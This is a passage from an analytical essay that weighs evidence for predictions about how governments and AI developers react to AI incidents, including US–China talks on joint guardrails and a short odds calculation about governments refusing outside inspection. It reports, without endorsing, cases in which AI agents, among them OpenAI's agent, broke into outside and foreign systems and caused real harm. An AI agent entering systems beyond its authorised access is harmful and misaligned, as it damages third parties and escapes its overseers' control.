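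For incidents abroad, Bessent's remark about "dangerous" models slightly supports the prediction, while Xi's courtesy slightly counts against it. A proper test would need an incident in which a Chinese company's agents accidentally broke into foreign systems and American officials commented on it, as they did on Hugging Face. Australia is a useful third party because it has no leading AI developer to defend. Its government publicly named OpenAI's agent, but a victim can report a break-in without calling anyone reckless.

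The developers' pauses would be stronger evidence if the break-ins had been true near misses, because people usually react more strongly to a failure than to a lucky escape. But agents did get into outside systems and caused some real harm. Even so, the episodes were mild compared with Damascus, after which the secretary of the Air Force still called the Titan missile "perfectly safe". The evidence on governments is mixed. Washington argued against new rules in September and announced joint guardrails in November, but KJZZ noted that neither their content nor a date for negotiating them was known.

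The score for agreements is firm but less informative than it looks. Governments refuse outside inspection for many reasons, including commercial secrets and fear of spies. Suppose that a government with too much faith in its own controls would insist on judging them itself 95 percent of the time, and that a realistic government would do so 80 percent of the time. Seeing it insist then multiplies the odds of overconfidence by only

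0.95 / 0.80 ≈ 1.2.

The prediction about safety techniques will be the next to get a real test if officials carry out the exchange that Bessent described. A list of general principles would support the prediction, but it would fail if engineers from both countries ran each other's tests on advanced models. Trump and Xi expected to meet again in December at the G20 summit in Miami, where they could decide what the joint guardrails will contain.
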